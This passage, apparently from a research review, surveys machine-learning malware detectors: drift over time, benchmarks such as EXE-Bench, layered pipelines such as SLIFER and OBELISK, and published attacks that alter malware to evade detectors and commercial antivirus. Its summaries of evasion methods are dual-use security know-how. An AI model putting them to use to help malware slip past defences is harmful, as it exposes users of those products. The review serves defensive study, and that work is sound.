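| Python packages from PyPI | Late 2024 and spring 2025 | Montaruli and colleagues (2025) | Under 1 |

The claim that researchers tested their methods only on older malware families is mostly true of the best-known poisoning experiments and several evasion defences. It is false for MalSets, the monotone detector of Herzog and colleagues, and for the adversarially trained Python detector. Newer Windows data are also available in *EMBER2024*, which runs to December 2024.

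The age of the files matters less than whether the training files predate the test files. The *TESSERACT* apps are old, but the experiment still shows how a detector performs on malware newer than its training data. A study that split malware from 2025 randomly between training and testing would be poor evidence about malware from 2026. Old data are a bigger problem for attacks that disguise malware with benign code, because popular apps from 2012 may look unusual to a detector trained on current ones.

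### Thirty Windows detectors in one benchmark

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 static Windows detectors on the same files and compared them in *EXE-Bench* (July 2026). One detector uses boosted decision trees on the hand-designed EMBER features. Five are neural networks that read a program's bytes directly, and one of these arranges the bytes as an image. The other 24 are certified versions of four of these networks. They classify a file by majority vote, either over randomly altered copies of the file or over chunks of it.

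Ponte and colleagues randomly split about 750,000 EMBER files dated 2017 or earlier, trained models on 80% and kept 10% for the first test. They then tested the unchanged models on programs from another dataset, Speakeasy, sorted into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022.

Their time score weights each period by its number of files:

T = Σ (nᵢ/n) · F1ᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of files in period i and n the total. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.9 on 900 files from one period and 0.3 on 100 files from another. Its time score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, while the plain mean is 0.60. AUT would also give 0.60. Ponte and colleagues prefer weighting because a period with very few files can distort an unweighted average.

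Weighting periods by their number of files also has a drawback, because that number depends on how the dataset was collected. A detector that fails for four months has failed its users even if the dataset holds few files from those months. In *EXE-Bench*, the final period contains 18,864 of roughly 43,500 files, so the first four months of 2022 account for 43% of the time score.

For the attack test, Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 programs from the EMBER test set. The changes ranged from overwriting a largely unused header to adding megabytes of content from benign software, and the attacker could send up to 500 queries per file. The score is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes, scaled to a maximum of 1, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that a detector caught 80% of the altered files. Very large changes affect the area much more than small ones.

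The speed score is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time per file in seconds on an ordinary processor. The overall score is the mean of the other four columns.

| Model | Files up to 2017 | Files from 2019–2022 | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
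| BBDnn with fixed-size chunk voting | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn with random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv with fixed-size chunk voting | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| MalConv with random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| NGramConv, a small network for byte sequences | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
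| ResNet18, which reads the bytes as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The feature-based model and MalConv performed equally well on the ordinary test but very differently on the later files. A developer who saw only the first result would have had no reason to prefer either. NGramConv lost less performance on the later files than any other network but had almost no resistance to attack, so a model that keeps working on newer malware isn't necessarily robust.

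Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features still matter for Windows malware. The result supports this, but only one of the 30 models uses such features, and it is also the only one built from decision trees. Training a neural network on the same features would help show whether the features or the trees explain the result. BBDnn's robustness may come partly from its small input, because content added beyond the first 100 KB can't affect its output. Attacks that take that limit into account might succeed more often.

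### Results for the certified models

The certified models scored between 0.40 and 0.66 on the later files and between 0.04 and 0.62 under attack. Every certified version of BBDnn and MalConv scored lower under attack than the plain network. Ponte and colleagues suggest that after an attacker adds a lot of benign content, many of the chunks or shortened copies contain mostly benign bytes and are therefore classified as benign. Certification helped most versions of the two weakest networks, but none of these scored above 0.19 under attack.

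These results are consistent with the certificates, which cover much smaller or more restricted changes. They show that a model certified against small changes may be no more robust to large ones, and may even be less robust.

The certified models are probably even less robust than these results suggest. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computation, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files prepared against other models. An attacker who targeted a certified model itself could expect to do better. The random-deletion models used 100 shortened copies per file instead of the original method's 1,000, but still took about three seconds per file (a speed score of 0.05), compared with 0.14 seconds for the feature-based model. If the ranking ignored speed, BBDnn with random deletion would rise from 22nd place to fourth.

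### Weaknesses in the test over time

The dates of the later files are uncertain. Ponte and colleagues used the timestamp that a compiler writes into a Windows program, but a malware author can change this timestamp. They discarded impossible dates but had no good way to check the rest. Only 33% of the files were on VirusTotal, and users had first submitted 45% of those after the dataset's collection date. A file in the 2019 group may therefore be from 2021.

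The later files also came from a different source and belonged to only seven malware families. Part of the fall from 0.99 to 0.78, or to 0.52, may therefore reflect the change of dataset rather than the passage of time. The best models' scores went up and down between periods instead of declining steadily, which could be due to the change of dataset, wrong dates or small groups. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows and PDF files than in Android apps.

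All 5,000 programs in the attack test came from the same period as the training data, so the benchmark tests ageing and attacks only separately. An attacker might need to change new malware only slightly to evade a detector that has become less certain about it, in which case the feature-based model's 0.80 would overstate its resistance in 2022. Ponte and colleagues also chose unpacked programs to avoid breaking them, and *EXE-Bench* leaves out adversarially trained models because of the computation they require.

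### Withholding doubtful verdicts

Some defenders try to recognise files on which an ageing model is unreliable. Transcendent (2022), a successor to a system called Transcend, does this with conformal p-values, which compare a new file with labelled files whose fit is already known:

1. Measure how poorly each labelled file fits its own class. With a linear model, a malicious file fits poorly if it lies close to the boundary or on the benign side.
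2. Measure how poorly the new file would fit each class.
3. For each class, calculate the p-value, which is the share of labelled files in that class that fit no better than the new file.
4. Call the p-value of the predicted class the credibility of the verdict, and one minus the p-value of the other class its confidence.
5. Reject the verdict if credibility or confidence is below a chosen threshold.

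Suppose the model calls a file malware, but only 20 of 1,000 known malicious files fit the malicious class as poorly as this one, so the credibility is 0.02. If only 10 of 1,000 benign files fit the benign class as poorly as this file does, the confidence is 0.99. The file resembles neither class, as a member of a new malware family might. Transcendent would reject the verdict because of its low credibility, and an analyst could then examine the file.

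Computing these values exactly can require retraining the model for each labelled file. Transcendent saves time by setting labelled files aside for calibration. One version uses a single calibration set, and another combines the results from several splits.

CADE (2021) measures distance instead. It trains an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. For each class it finds the centre, the typical distance m of known files from that centre, and the typical deviation s from m. A new file at distance d from the centre gets the score

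A = |d − m| / s.

If known files in a family usually lie 2 units from its centre, with a typical deviation of 0.5, a file at distance 5 scores 6. CADE treats a file as drifting if its score is high for every class. It also looks for the features that contribute most to the distance, so an analyst can see why the file is unusual. An evasive file might not be flagged if the attacker's changes move it close to the centre of the benign files.

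### Using a drift detector against evasion

An attacker's changes can also make a file unusual, so He and colleagues tested whether Transcendent would flag evasive malware. They took 1,000 malicious apps that Drebin detected and 1,000 detected by another Android system, APIGraph. With up to 30 queries per app, the AdvDroidZero attack produced 600 apps that evaded Drebin and 551 that evaded APIGraph. He and colleagues counted an evasive app as caught if both its credibility and its confidence were low, which suggests that the app fits its predicted class badly and the other class rather well.

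All three versions of Transcendent flagged most of the evasive apps, and the version with several splits flagged nearly all of them. In this experiment, unlike in their poisoning study, He and colleagues also trained the detectors on apps older than the test apps.

He and colleagues do not report how many ordinary apps the same rule would flag. They set the thresholds at quartiles of the credibility and confidence scores of correctly classified apps. At the top quartile, 75% of those apps have low credibility and 75% have low confidence, so at least 50% have both (75% + 75% − 100%) and would be flagged. At the lowest quartile, the rule would flag at most 25% of them, which could still be far too many for a commercial product.

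Genuine drift would cause more false alarms, since a new version of a benign app can look as unfamiliar as disguised malware. He and colleagues recommend using the method soon after training, when there is less drift. Drebin's results in *TESSERACT* suggest that this period is short, since its AUT was already 0.75 in the first three months, ten points below its cross-validation score. The attacker also did not try to evade Transcendent.

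### Choosing which files to label

Retraining can restore accuracy, but analysts can't label every new file. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) developed an active-learning method that chooses which Android apps analysts should label. Their model learns to place apps from the same malware family close together, other malware further away and benign apps further still.

The method provisionally treats the model's verdict on a new app as correct and calculates how badly the app then fits among similar known apps. A bad fit suggests that the verdict is wrong or that the app is of a new kind. Analysts label the apps with the worst fit, and the model continues training with those labels.

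He and colleagues report that, on data covering more than seven years, the method reduced the share of missed malware from 14% to 9% and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. Changing the threshold alone could not have lowered both rates. But the method assumes that apps that are hard to classify also look hard to classify, and in the experiment by Herzog and colleagues, an attacker made the unconstrained detector less accurate by keeping altered apps out of the selection.

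### Attacking a detector that adapts to drift

In April 2026, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked AdvDA, a Windows detector designed to adapt with few new labels. (This Li is not one of the reviewers discussed earlier.) AdvDA converts each program into an image and trains two networks against each other. One tries to tell old files from new ones by their features. The other produces features that make this difficult while still separating malware from benign software. Training minimises

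L_old + λ₁ L_new + λ₂ D,

where L_old and L_new are the classification errors on old and new labelled files, and D measures how well the first network can separate the two periods. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. If the features look alike in both periods, knowledge from the many old labels should carry over to the new files.

Li and colleagues used malware from March to December 2024. In each month, between 27% and 50% of the families had not appeared the month before. The researchers trained the detector on files from March to May plus 500 newly labelled files from one later month, then tested it on files from the month after that. They repeated this for five test months, from August to December.

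The tests used two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker had perfect knowledge and could slightly change every pixel of the image, without having to build a program that produced the changed image. In the other, called MalGuise, the attacker altered the control flow of working programs and saw only the detector's score. The defences trained AdvDA on files altered by one of these attacks. All figures are averages over the five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

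| Altered files used in training | Success of larger pixel changes | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel changes, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Protecting a model against one attack gave it little or no protection against the other. Protection also depended on the size of the changes within one kind of attack. Training a model on smaller pixel changes reduced the success rate of such changes to 3.2%, but larger ones still succeeded 75.9% of the time.

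The most useful defence, training on new malware altered by MalGuise, took fairly little time. It more than halved that attack's success and had almost no effect on ordinary detection. Altering the old malware as well took far longer and made the detector miss more than two thirds of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues think that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so altered old files resemble neither ordinary malware nor the new attacks. With pixel changes, which are more general, altering the old files too did help.

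Before any attack, AdvDA missed about 30% of the new malware. Either drift or the shortage of labels was therefore a larger problem for this detector than MalGuise, which evaded detection with about one in eight of the previously detected samples it was tested on. The pixel attack had a 100% success rate, but this doesn't show that anyone could build programs corresponding to the altered images.

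MalGuise's low success is surprising because the same attack evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time when Li and colleagues checked it. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network smooths out small local changes. Yet the image-based ResNet18 in *EXE-Bench*, which has the same network design, failed against even the weakest attacks. The two studies used different attacks, and AdvDA started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, so it is too early to conclude that the image format adds any robustness.

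The success rates may also be too low. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine models had detected, so that they could compare the models on the same files. This left between 54 and 541 files per test. These were the easiest files to recognise, because even a model that detected less than a third of the malware had detected them. Malware close to the decision boundary would probably need fewer changes to evade detection.

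The benign files, taken from clean Windows installations and common applications, had no dates, and Li and colleagues assumed that benign software stayed the same throughout. The test therefore follows *TESSERACT*'s time-order rule only for malware, and it can't show whether new versions of benign programs would cause false alarms. Malware made up about a third of the files, far more than on a typical computer.

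Like Lucas and colleagues, Li and colleagues propose combining models that each specialise in one attack. Li and colleagues' version would flag a file if any of the models did, but they leave testing it to future work.

### New campaigns with only a few samples

Even 500 labelled files may be more than a defender has in the first days of a campaign. *Phantomware* (Rullo, October 2026) tries to improve detection from a handful of samples. Adversarial training with working programs is one option, but the defender has to run each altered program to check that it still works, and the process may yield only a few similar variants, or none. It also usually relies on a detector that already recognises the family, which the defender doesn't have.

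Phantomware creates artificial malware without building programs. It uses an existing detector that represents each file as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and finds directions in this space that distinguish malware from benign software. It then moves the points for typical benign files along these directions and continues training the detector on the moved points as malware. Because the method chooses where to put these points, it can guarantee that they are varied, whereas methods that search for evasive files tend to produce points crowded along the detector's existing boundary.

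Rullo reports better detection of unseen variants in real malware families and greater robustness to malware altered to evade detection. The method guarantees that the artificial points are varied, but not that they resemble what attackers will release next. Rullo gives the example of ransomware that stops encrypting files directly and instead injects its code into another process. Rewriting the old program's instructions would not produce such a change, and artificial points would help only if some of them lay near the new version. Because these points start out as benign files, training on them could also move the decision boundary too far into benign software. The false positive rate on new benign programs is therefore as important a test of this method as the number of new variants it detects.

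## Tests on pipelines with several detection layers

Most of the experiments described so far tested one model at a time, and *EXE-Bench* ranked its 30 models separately. But antivirus products usually combine several detectors. Microsoft describes small models on the customer's computer that return a verdict within milliseconds, larger cloud models that return one within seconds, and models that classify suspicious files by their behaviour in a sandbox. Sandbox analysis can take much longer. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a ransomware outbreak in which sandbox-based models provided protection in 14 minutes.

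Layers are detectors that examine a file one after another, and all of them work during stage 4 of a detector's life. Each layer that learns from data has its own dataset, features and training. *FDM* (2026) describes a typical product that checks a file against known signatures, scores its behaviour with a local model and uploads suspicious files to the vendor's cloud. If the cloud analysis confirms a threat, the vendor sends out new signatures and an updated model, so the layers' verdicts influence the next round of training.

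Testing only one model can make a product look weaker or stronger than it is. Malware that evades the static model may still match a signature, but a mistake in an early layer can keep a file from reaching a later detector that would have flagged it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the second problem in Gmail. Gmail checks attachments for signatures, then uses a model to identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner. The researchers had Gmail's permission and knew the model's parameters, which were public at the time. By changing at most 13 bytes, they made the model misidentify 90% of files without breaking them. One malicious PDF also got through the whole system to their own account, apparently because the PDF scanner never examined it. The 90% applies only to the file-type model,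 and a single PDF can't show how often malware would get through. Google has since deployed a hardened model. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled it only 20% of the time.

### SLIFER and files that crash the analysis

*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) built a Windows pipeline from existing detectors. The pipeline checks a file against about 2,700 signatures, then runs MalConv, boosted trees on EMBER features, and finally Nebula, a neural network that reads a report of the program's behaviour. The report comes from an emulator, which imitates Windows and needs less computation than a full virtual machine. The pipeline stops at the first alarm, so malware took 0.2 seconds on average, while benign files took 6.3 seconds because they normally have to pass every layer.

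The emulator failed so often that Nebula, used alone, couldn't analyse 45% of the 27,500 test files from 2022. Researchers often discard such files, but a product has to give the user an answer. SLIFER passes a file to the next layer when an analysis fails, and labels it benign if the last layer fails too. The table compares this rule with the opposite one.

| Verdict when the last analysis fails | Malware detected | Benign files flagged |
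|---|---|---|
| Benign | 89% | 6.4% |
| Malware | 96% | 26% |

A pipeline that treats files as harmless when it can't analyse them gives attackers another way to evade it, but blocking all such files would make the product unusable. In one attack test, 14% of the altered malware evaded SLIFER, about half of it because the analysis failed.

Ponte and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that SLIFER outperforms its individual models. After they adjusted the thresholds to give a similar number of false alarms, the boosted trees alone detected 95% of the malware in the 2022 data and flagged 7.1% of the benign files, while SLIFER detected 92% and flagged 6.1%.

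Before that adjustment, the dynamic layer had raised ordinary detection by only one percentage point, but it helped more under attack. Of 388 malicious programs altered to evade the boosted trees, the full pipeline detected 86%. Without the dynamic layer it detected 76%, and without signatures 71%. Signatures were so useful partly because the attack added content from other programs, and some of this content happened to match a signature. However, the changes also stopped a few signatures from matching.

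### Training models on files that signatures miss

If signatures stop a file, the model behind them never has to classify it. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) therefore removed from the training data every file that matched a signature, including 16,329 malicious ones. They also removed known Windows system files. At a false positive rate of about 1%, signatures combined with models trained on the remaining files detected roughly as much malware as models trained on the full data. The combination was also more robust when attackers added benign content.

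In Ponte and colleagues' attack tests, the models trained on filtered data had signatures in front of them and the ordinary models did not, so the results don't show that filtering made the models more robust. Ponte and colleagues attribute the improvement to the signatures. Measuring the effect of filtering would require putting the same signatures in front of both kinds of model.

The signatures also created a minimum false positive rate, because they wrongly flagged between 0.89% and 0.96% of benign test files and changing the model's threshold couldn't undo those alarms. A company that needed a rate of 0.1% would have to remove or correct the faulty signatures first.

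### OBELISK's three layers

In their next system, OBELISK (September 2026), Ponte and colleagues discarded every signature that raised a false alarm on the training data, which left 236. OBELISK examines a file in three steps:

1. Compare it with the 236 malware signatures and a list of 2,648 known Windows system files. A match ends the analysis.
2. Use boosted trees on EMBER features to estimate p, the probability that the file is malware.
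3. If p is uncertain, run the file in an emulator and let Nebula give the final verdict.

A parameter δ determines what counts as uncertain:

- If p ≤ δ, the file is benign.
- If p ≥ 1 − δ, the file is malware.
- If p lies between δ and 1 − δ, the file goes to the emulator.

*Don't Trust Us* (2026) uses a similar design for Android, with two thresholds and dynamic analysis for the apps in between.

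OBELISK's standard version lacks this filter. Its static model can end the analysis only by raising an alarm, and all other files go to the emulator. The other three versions use the filter and differ in their training data.

| Version | Two thresholds | Training data for the static model | Training data for the dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 usable reports |
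| OBV1 | Yes | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 usable reports |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 files not settled by signatures | All 67,611 usable reports |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 files not settled by signatures | 3,373 to 59,461 reports on uncertain files |

Ponte and colleagues tested each of the three filtered versions with 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. With the standard version, this makes 37 configurations.

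### One file and two thresholds

Suppose a new program steals passwords and matches no signature. The static model scores it 0.99. The attacker then adds content from harmless software, which lowers the score to 0.02. The table shows both versions of the program and a harmless game that scores 0.01. All three scores are invented, and the standard version is assumed to raise an alarm at 0.5.

| File | Score p | Standard version | Filter with δ = 0.037 | Filter with δ = 0.003 |
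|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original password stealer | 0.99 | Malware, no emulation | Malware, no emulation | Emulation |
| Altered password stealer | 0.02 | Emulation | Benign, no emulation | Emulation |
| Harmless game | 0.01 | Emulation | Benign, no emulation | Emulation |

With δ = 0.037, the filter clears the game in a fraction of a second and avoids about eight seconds of emulation. It also clears the altered password stealer, which would still steal passwords if it ran in the emulator, so the attacker has to fool only the static model. With δ = 0.003, Nebula may detect the altered file, but the game also takes longer to check.

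A smaller δ is not always safer, because it also raises the upper threshold. Nebula then has to classify the original password stealer, which the static model had recognised. If Nebula misclassifies it, the product misses malware that it would have stopped at a larger δ. This may explain why OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust at intermediate values of δ, around 0.003 and 0.005. On ordinary files, detection fell as more of them went to Nebula, because Nebula was less accurate than the static model.

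### Detection and speed

Ponte and colleagues trained OBELISK mainly on files from January 2022 and tested it on 17,495 malicious files from April 2022 and 19,809 benign files. They set each configuration to a false positive rate of about 1%.

OBV3 with δ = 0.037 was the fastest configuration to train and still detected about 96% of the malware. OBV1, OBV2 and the standard version all needed at least 100 hours of training, mostly for emulation, which took about 8.1 seconds per file. At that rate, producing 67,611 reports takes more than six days, while producing the 3,373 used by the fastest configuration takes less than eight hours.

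Scanning speed depended mostly on the filter. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Nearly half of the test files got a correct verdict only after emulation. In the filtered configurations that Ponte and colleagues examined in detail, the static model alone decided the verdict for about 80% of the files.

The standard version would probably be even slower on an ordinary computer. About half of the test files were benign, and benign files are the ones that usually reach the emulator. If nearly every file were benign, the average, excluding system files on the list of known programs, could approach the full eight seconds.

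### Four levels of attacker knowledge

Ponte and colleagues ran the attack tests on 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families. The simulated attackers added benign content or padding without changing what the programs did. They prepared the altered files against a substitute or the layers they knew, then tried them on the whole pipeline. An attack counted as successful if at least one version of a program evaded detection.

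Even the best-informed attacker did not know the thresholds or have access to the dynamic model. The last column shows the approximate share of attacks that signatures stopped in the standard version.

| Attacker's knowledge | Model used to prepare the attack | Attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | A substitute | 75% |
| Signatures | The real signatures and a substitute | 25% |
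| Static model | The real static model | 75% |
| Signatures and static model | Both real layers | 25% |

The 75% is surprisingly high, because the signatures correctly identified only about 13% of the ordinary test set. Even if all of those files were malicious, they would make up only about 28% of the malware, assuming the mix of files stayed the same. The signatures therefore seem to have stopped many attacks because of the content the attackers added, as in the SLIFER experiment. When the attackers avoided such content, the share of attacks stopped fell to roughly the ordinary detection rate.

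This makes 75% a poor estimate of protection against a careful attacker. The 25% may also be too high, because the attacks only added content and couldn't remove a signature already in the malware. An attacker with the source code could rewrite the parts that match the signature.

The standard version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker, and tied with other configurations when the attacker knew only the static model. OBV3 was the least robust of the four designs. With δ = 0.037, its dynamic model was trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost no attacks that got past the first two layers. A dynamic model trained on all the reports provided some protection.

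OBELISK also answers the question the 2025 study left open, because every configuration had the same signatures. Training on less data did not improve robustness. Ponte and colleagues conclude that filtering reduces computation but weakens protection.

They recommend the standard version if robustness matters more than delay, and OBV3 with δ = 0.003 as a general compromise. For a vendor that can accept long training but needs fast scans, they recommend OBV1 with δ = 0.003, which was nearly as robust as the standard version and much faster in use. This looks like the most practical choice for a large antivirus company, which can spread the cost of training over many customers.

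### How the limits could bias the results

Ponte and colleagues didn't attack OBELISK's dynamic layer because they found no stable public software for such attacks, and they expect their robustness figures to be optimistic as a result. The omission could also affect how the versions rank. The standard version sends every file that the static model doesn't flag to the dynamic layer, so an attacker who can disguise a program's behaviour might reduce that version's advantage over the filtered ones.

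The attackers also couldn't query the complete system and use its verdicts to improve their files, which again makes the system look more robust than it is. Ponte and colleagues argue that stronger attacks would support their comparison between configurations, but such attacks could weaken some configurations more than others. They avoided repeated queries because each one may have to wait for the emulator. That was a serious obstacle with 700 programs and 37 configurations, but an attacker with one program and one target could make 500 attempts in a little over an hour at eight seconds each.

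The data include packed files, but Ponte and colleagues did not measure how many or test them separately. The static model may partly recognise packing instead of malware, as the classifiers of Aghakhani and colleagues did, and this would inflate its detection rate. The effect on robustness is harder to predict, since packing might weaken the static layer and leave more of the detection to the dynamic one.

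Only three months separate the training malware from the test malware, so the 96% detection rate probably overstates how well OBELISK would work after a year or two. About half of the benign test files came from another source in 2024, which could make benign files easier or harder to recognise. The signatures date from April 2025, three years after the test malware, so some may rely on knowledge that nobody had in 2022. That would make the signature layer look better than it would have been at the time.

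OBELISK's results also exclude files that the software could not analyse. This keeps errors from distorting the comparison, but SLIFER's results suggest that such files are common and that some attacks succeed because the software cannot analyse the file. A product that labelled these files benign would probably miss more malware than OBELISK reports, while one that labelled them malicious would raise more false alarms.

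### Overloading the slow layer

The attacks on OBELISK slowed it down even when they failed to evade it. The altered files were larger, so the static layer took longer to process them, and more of them needed emulation. Ponte and colleagues did not test an attacker who sends many uncertain files to overload the emulator, and left this to future work.

In *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization*, Gkritsis, Patsakis and Stergiopoulos (2025) tested a related attack on 18 products and platforms, using a program designed to overload them. Seven failed to process or display the program's behaviour. The software behind dynamic analysis can therefore fail under load, but the overload in this test came from a single program's activity rather than a queue of uncertain files.

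*A Panda?* (2020) is closer to the problem in OBELISK, although it tested image classifiers rather than malware detectors. These classifiers save time by stopping early when they are confident, and small changes to the images removed 90% to 100% of that efficiency gain. A similar attack on a malware pipeline would have to keep files between the two thresholds without breaking the files.

The damage would depend on whether users can open a file while it waits for the dynamic verdict. A longer queue gives malware more time to act if they can, and stops people from using harmless programs if the product blocks every waiting file.

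## Tests on commercial products and reports of real attacks

Commercial antivirus products are closed, unlike research systems such as OBELISK, which anyone can open and measure. Ponte and colleagues point out that outsiders can only infer how the products' layers fit together. Testing organisations such as AV-TEST publish detection rates and false alarms for many products, but they don't measure robustness to malware altered to evade detection. To study that, researchers have to alter malware themselves, scan it with the products and record the verdicts.

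### How often products miss altered malware

In early tests, ordinary obfuscation could hide known malware from products. Rastogi and colleagues tried it on ten Android products in 2014, and Hammad and colleagues measured the effect of 29 obfuscation techniques in 2018. Both studies belong to stage 2, according to He and colleagues. A team from Georgia Tech instead used the products' own verdicts to learn how to evade them. According to Dark Reading's *'AVPass' Sneaks Malware Past Android Antivirus Apps* (2017), the team's altered malware got past nearly all of 58 Android products on VirusTotal.

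Later attacks targeted learned detectors and then commercial products. *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdvDroidZero worked against commercial antivirus products as well as research models. The success rate of about 90% mentioned earlier comes from the review by He and colleagues, which shares two authors with the AdvDroidZero study. How to interpret such a figure depends on whether a file had to get past one engine or several.

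*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) gives separate results for five Windows products. The researchers tested MalGuise, the attack that Li and colleagues later used against AdvDA, on 1,000 malicious files. The table shows the better of two versions of the attack. The last column gives the share of evading files in which the attack had changed only one block of code.

| Product | Attack success | Evading files with one changed block |
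|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 13% | 88% |
| ClamAV | 32% | 98% |
| Comodo | 36% | 94% |
| McAfee | 52% | 97% |
| Microsoft's ATP | 75% | 38% |

The often-quoted success rate of about 75% is the highest of five rates, which average 42%. Against three research models, the same attack's success rate was mostly above 95%.

Some of the evading files may also have stopped working. The researchers ran a sample of altered programs in a sandbox and compared their system calls with those of the originals. Because malware can behave differently each time it runs, they first ran the originals twice to measure normal variation. By this standard, over 91% of the altered programs still behaved like the originals. The sample came from files that had evaded the research models, so the share could be different among files that evaded the products.

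*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (May 2026) also reports that commercial products were much harder to evade than EMBER, a standard research model from 2018, and that leading products resisted better than others on VirusTotal. Success against an old public model is therefore a poor estimate of success against a good current product. *Breaking the Black Box* (September 2026) tries to infer products' decision boundaries at the level of individual bytes.

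### What a test on a closed product can show

When a product misses an altered file, researchers usually can't tell which layer failed. If the product flags a worm because it matches a signature, a small change to the right bytes breaks the match, and the worm gets through even though no learned model has misclassified it. The MalGuise results leave this possibility open, since changing one block was usually enough to evade four of the five products. ClamAV, for example, relies heavily on signatures. An evasion rate for a whole product is therefore weak evidence about any one stage of a machine-learning detector.

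Results from VirusTotal may also differ from those on customers' computers. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* warns that vendors may configure their products differently for VirusTotal, for instance without dynamic analysis in the cloud, so a customer's copy might stop a file that the VirusTotal version let through. The MalGuise researchers ran the five products on a separate machine instead, but their results could still depend on which cloud services were active.

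Products also change from day to day. Vendors can obtain files from scanning services and update their detectors, so a test may help a product recognise the files that evaded it. Scanning the altered files again after a day, a week and a month would show how long evasion lasts.

Testing more files wouldn't solve these problems. With 1,000 files, the margin of error on the 75% result is already less than three percentage points, which is smaller than the uncertainty about what the researchers measured.

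A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a product is robust, either. Ponte and colleagues explain that researchers can currently test a complete commercial system only by creating attack files against a single model and trying them on the product. An attack designed for Kaspersky's whole pipeline might succeed more than 13% of the time.

### Defences in live use

A study by He and colleagues found that researchers had tested some attacks on real systems but none of the defences. Two studies from 2025 partly fill this gap. Montaruli and colleagues tested an adversarially trained detector on new PyPI uploads, and it found a few more malicious packages than a detector trained the ordinary way. Nasr and colleagues developed the hardened file-type model that Google now uses in Gmail.

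Because the original model was public, Nasr and colleagues first tried retraining a private version from a different random starting point. This reduced the success rate of ten-byte changes from 90% to 35%. An attacker could regain much of the lost success rate by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

Adversarial training on changes of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. Attacks with larger changes than those used in training still succeeded almost every time.

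The defence that Google deployed borrows from cryptography:

1. Take 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file, as the original model did.
2. Divide them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
3. Scramble each block with a secret key, using one round of the AES cipher. Full AES encryption uses at least ten rounds.
4. Classify the scrambled bytes with a model trained on bytes scrambled with the same key.

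Changing one byte of the file now changes several bytes of the model's input, and an attacker without the key can't easily predict how. Identical blocks always produce identical results, so the model can still learn to recognise file types from patterns such as the standard opening of a certain kind of document. Further rounds would hide more of these patterns and make the model less accurate. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

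Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys, and it greatly reduced the success of transfer attacks. It doesn't protect a model whose key and parameters have leaked, and an attacker who can send very many queries may get around it. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works because file types have very different byte patterns. Malware and benign programs of the same type may differ more subtly, so scrambling could reduce a malware detector's accuracy more.

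The Gmail deployment only partly fills the gap in field evaluation. Nasr and colleagues measured robustness on 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 file types, rather than on Gmail's traffic. They don't report how many attacks the new model has stopped since deployment, or how often it sends ordinary attachments to the wrong scanner. Neither this study nor the one on PyPI measured how well a defended malware detector stops real attackers trying to evade it.

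### Whether real attackers need machine learning

Many evasion studies use gradients to choose changes to a file. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers in practice choose methods that take less effort. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess".

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures of AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others, and the project's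 website shows screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The pages used tricks that had been known for decades.

The first layers of Facebook's spam detection system block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change made a difference.

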